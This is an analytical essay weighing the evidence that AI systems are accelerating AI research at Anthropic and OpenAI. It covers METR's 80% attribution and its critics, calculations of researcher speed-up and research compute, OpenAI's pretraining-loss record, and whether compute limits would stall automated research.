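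METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the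 full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The published data also fit other explanations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points match quite well with a one-time jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. A jump from a larger model is an ordinary effect of compute, but the steeper slope would still need an explanation.

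The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 could come from reinforcement learning rather than AI-run research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, but did so by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later. Each company sped up only once. If AI-run research had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

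This objection fits two other facts. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, most of which may have sped up earlier. Growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024 and has not clearly sped up again. AI-run research can't explain a change that began when AI agents were still little use to researchers, though it could explain why the fast pace has lasted. Similarly, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the leading developers' combined revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, largely because Anthropic, which had always grown faster than OpenAI, became a bigger part of the total.

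### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what it would imply for the researchers if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first considers algorithms and training compute. If each supplied about half of the earlier growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. She then divides algorithmic progress between labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery through labor alone takes nine times as much labor, since the square root of nine is three, so the range becomes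 four to nine. Finally, she raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense requires more than writing ten times as much code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as a gain from AI that Anthropic would be equally happy to swap for having each technical employee do four hours of work every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the gain met that standard.

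METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a controlled experiment, gives a smaller number. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures only the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. METR calls the study a pilot, and it covered a single task.

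Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Cotra's kind of calculation gives AI credit for extra experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible developer gives researchers more chips. If labor and research compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

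Suppose software progress tripled because labor and research compute both tripled. If a compute shortage had held research compute flat, AI alone would have made software progress only 3^0.55 = 1.8 times as fast, and overall progress would have been about 1.4 times its old pace instead of twice.

Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic as much as the last, which is doubtful when chips are scarce and customers want them too. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, Tadepalli responds that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles.

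Anthropic's budget makes it look unlikely that research compute ended the year at three times its usual trend. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To reach three times its trend, research compute would have had to grow 12-fold while the total grew fourfold. Its share of the total would then have tripled, which is impossible if research already took more than a third. If research compute reached only 1.5 times its trend, the increase would explain about a sixth of a threefold gain in software progress.

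But labor alone doesn't easily explain the acceleration either. Cotra allows much less for discoveries getting harder than Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year and then improve three times as fast for six months, they end up three times better than they would have been. With the parameter r at 0.95, a further improvement of the same size then takes about 3.2 times as much research, so keeping up the tripled pace takes about 9.5 times the normal research input. With compute on its usual trend and Greenblatt's weights, people would have to work about 60 times as fast, and nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that.

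Discoveries may not get harder as quickly as those equations assume. If they do, much of the acceleration came from something else, such as the late arrival of reinforcement learning. The 80% figure looks high on the public evidence, though METR based it partly on data its critics have not seen.

Anthropic's policy threshold for this kind of acceleration is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

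### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how well a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the levels as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

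Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The change is notable because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

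Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), another post by Mowshowitz, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The time horizon grew enormously over that period, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress must have come from reasoning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining started to improve again in 2026, possibly just as the first large gains from reinforcement learning were running out. That would explain why the time horizon kept growing quickly without speeding up further.

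It is less clear that AI-run research caused the fall in 2026. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president described the model that ended those failures as the product of two years of research. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply those two years of ordinary human research all at once and use the chips it had accumulated. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would be enough for one very large training run.

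The change looks less dramatic when averaged over the whole period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 or slightly lower, which is about 0.04 a year. If the recent fall was mostly catching up, the loss should soon go back to falling at about that rate. If AI-run research is driving it, the loss should keep falling quickly through 2027. Pachocki expects more than a brief recovery, and thinks AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

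The record has technical weaknesses as well. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would make GPT-4o look worse than it was and the stall look longer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits the text sample is small.

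Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He supports sharing such data but notes that the loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. The loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer's research as a whole has sped up.

### How far researchers can go with the same chips

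All of these gains came while developers' compute was still growing quickly. Barlark reports that METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in that time. But Tadepalli thinks METR saw no bottleneck because Anthropic expects to get more chips. One developer can also take chips from others, so its prospects are little evidence of what would happen if the world's supply slowed for everyone.

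People who expect compute to limit AI-run research point out that some ideas show their benefit only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while processing text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem and the benefit was hard to see. It became crucial once models grew. Even a very fast team might have abandoned it if they could run only small experiments.

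Patel and Han argue that much of the research on model design has removed obstacles to larger training runs, such as unstable calculations or insufficient memory. That research raised capability because developers had more compute each year, so it would matter less if the supply were fixed. An Anthropic researcher told METR that their team was now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

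The opposing argument relies on gains that small experiments can find. In Patel and Han's tests, better data gave a compute saving more than three times as large as better models did, and they cite Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such data improvements by trial and error. An AI system can filter a data set in hundreds of ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best version. Patel and Han caution that careful selection may help large models less, since large models have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also don't know whether AI-written text can replace new human text. If it can't, the largest source of gains so far will eventually run out.

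AI can also reduce the compute that experiments need. In METR's pilot, people used AI to make a training script run faster. Halving a script's running time lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, which is a direct replacement for more compute. These gains are limited because software can't make a chip exceed its maximum speed, and developers already work hard to get close to it.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes some experts who foresee several years of progress in one year from software alone, and others who expect the feedback loop to stop because discoveries get harder or compute runs short. The equations can at least show how much labor it would take to make up for a compute slowdown.

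A one-time increase in researchers' speed has a small effect. With r at 0.95 and Greenblatt's weights, making every researcher ten times as fast eventually leaves algorithms 3.3 times better than they would have been. At an elasticity of 0.454, that makes the time horizon 1.7 times as long, less than one doubling. The time horizon can keep growing faster than compute alone would allow only if research labor keeps growing. The next table gives the growth in research labor needed for a seven-month doubling, if research compute grows as fast as training compute.

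| Growth of compute per year | Growth of research labor needed |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold a year |
| 2.5-fold | 12-fold |
| 2-fold | 22-fold |
| 1.37-fold (flat spending) | 63-fold |

Labor here means the number of researchers multiplied by how fast each one works. The first row is already higher than the 1.6-fold yearly growth of OpenAI's staff, a sign of how rough these numbers are.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in the spring and about a 12-fold speed-up by November. That is a tripling in seven months, or 6.6-fold growth a year. If the workforce also grew 1.6-fold a year, research labor would grow about 11-fold, which is nearly enough to maintain the seven-month doubling if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but far too little if compute only doubles. This calculation relies on the staff's own reports, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. It also assumes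 that labor can keep replacing compute without limit, whereas in Davidson's example the speed-up stops at about 30-fold.

Research labor could keep growing at such rates if better AI sped up researchers, who then built better AI. Cotra expects this compounding by default, and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that research productivity would have to rise by 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the acceleration to sustain itself. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's version of the index at 29 points a year, or about 17 points in seven months. A threefold gain in productivity over 17 points is about 7% per point, roughly half of what is needed. The two indexes aren't identical, and the staff's reports could be wrong in either direction. On these figures, AI-run research produces more progress from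 each year's compute, but progress would still slow if the compute supply stopped growing.
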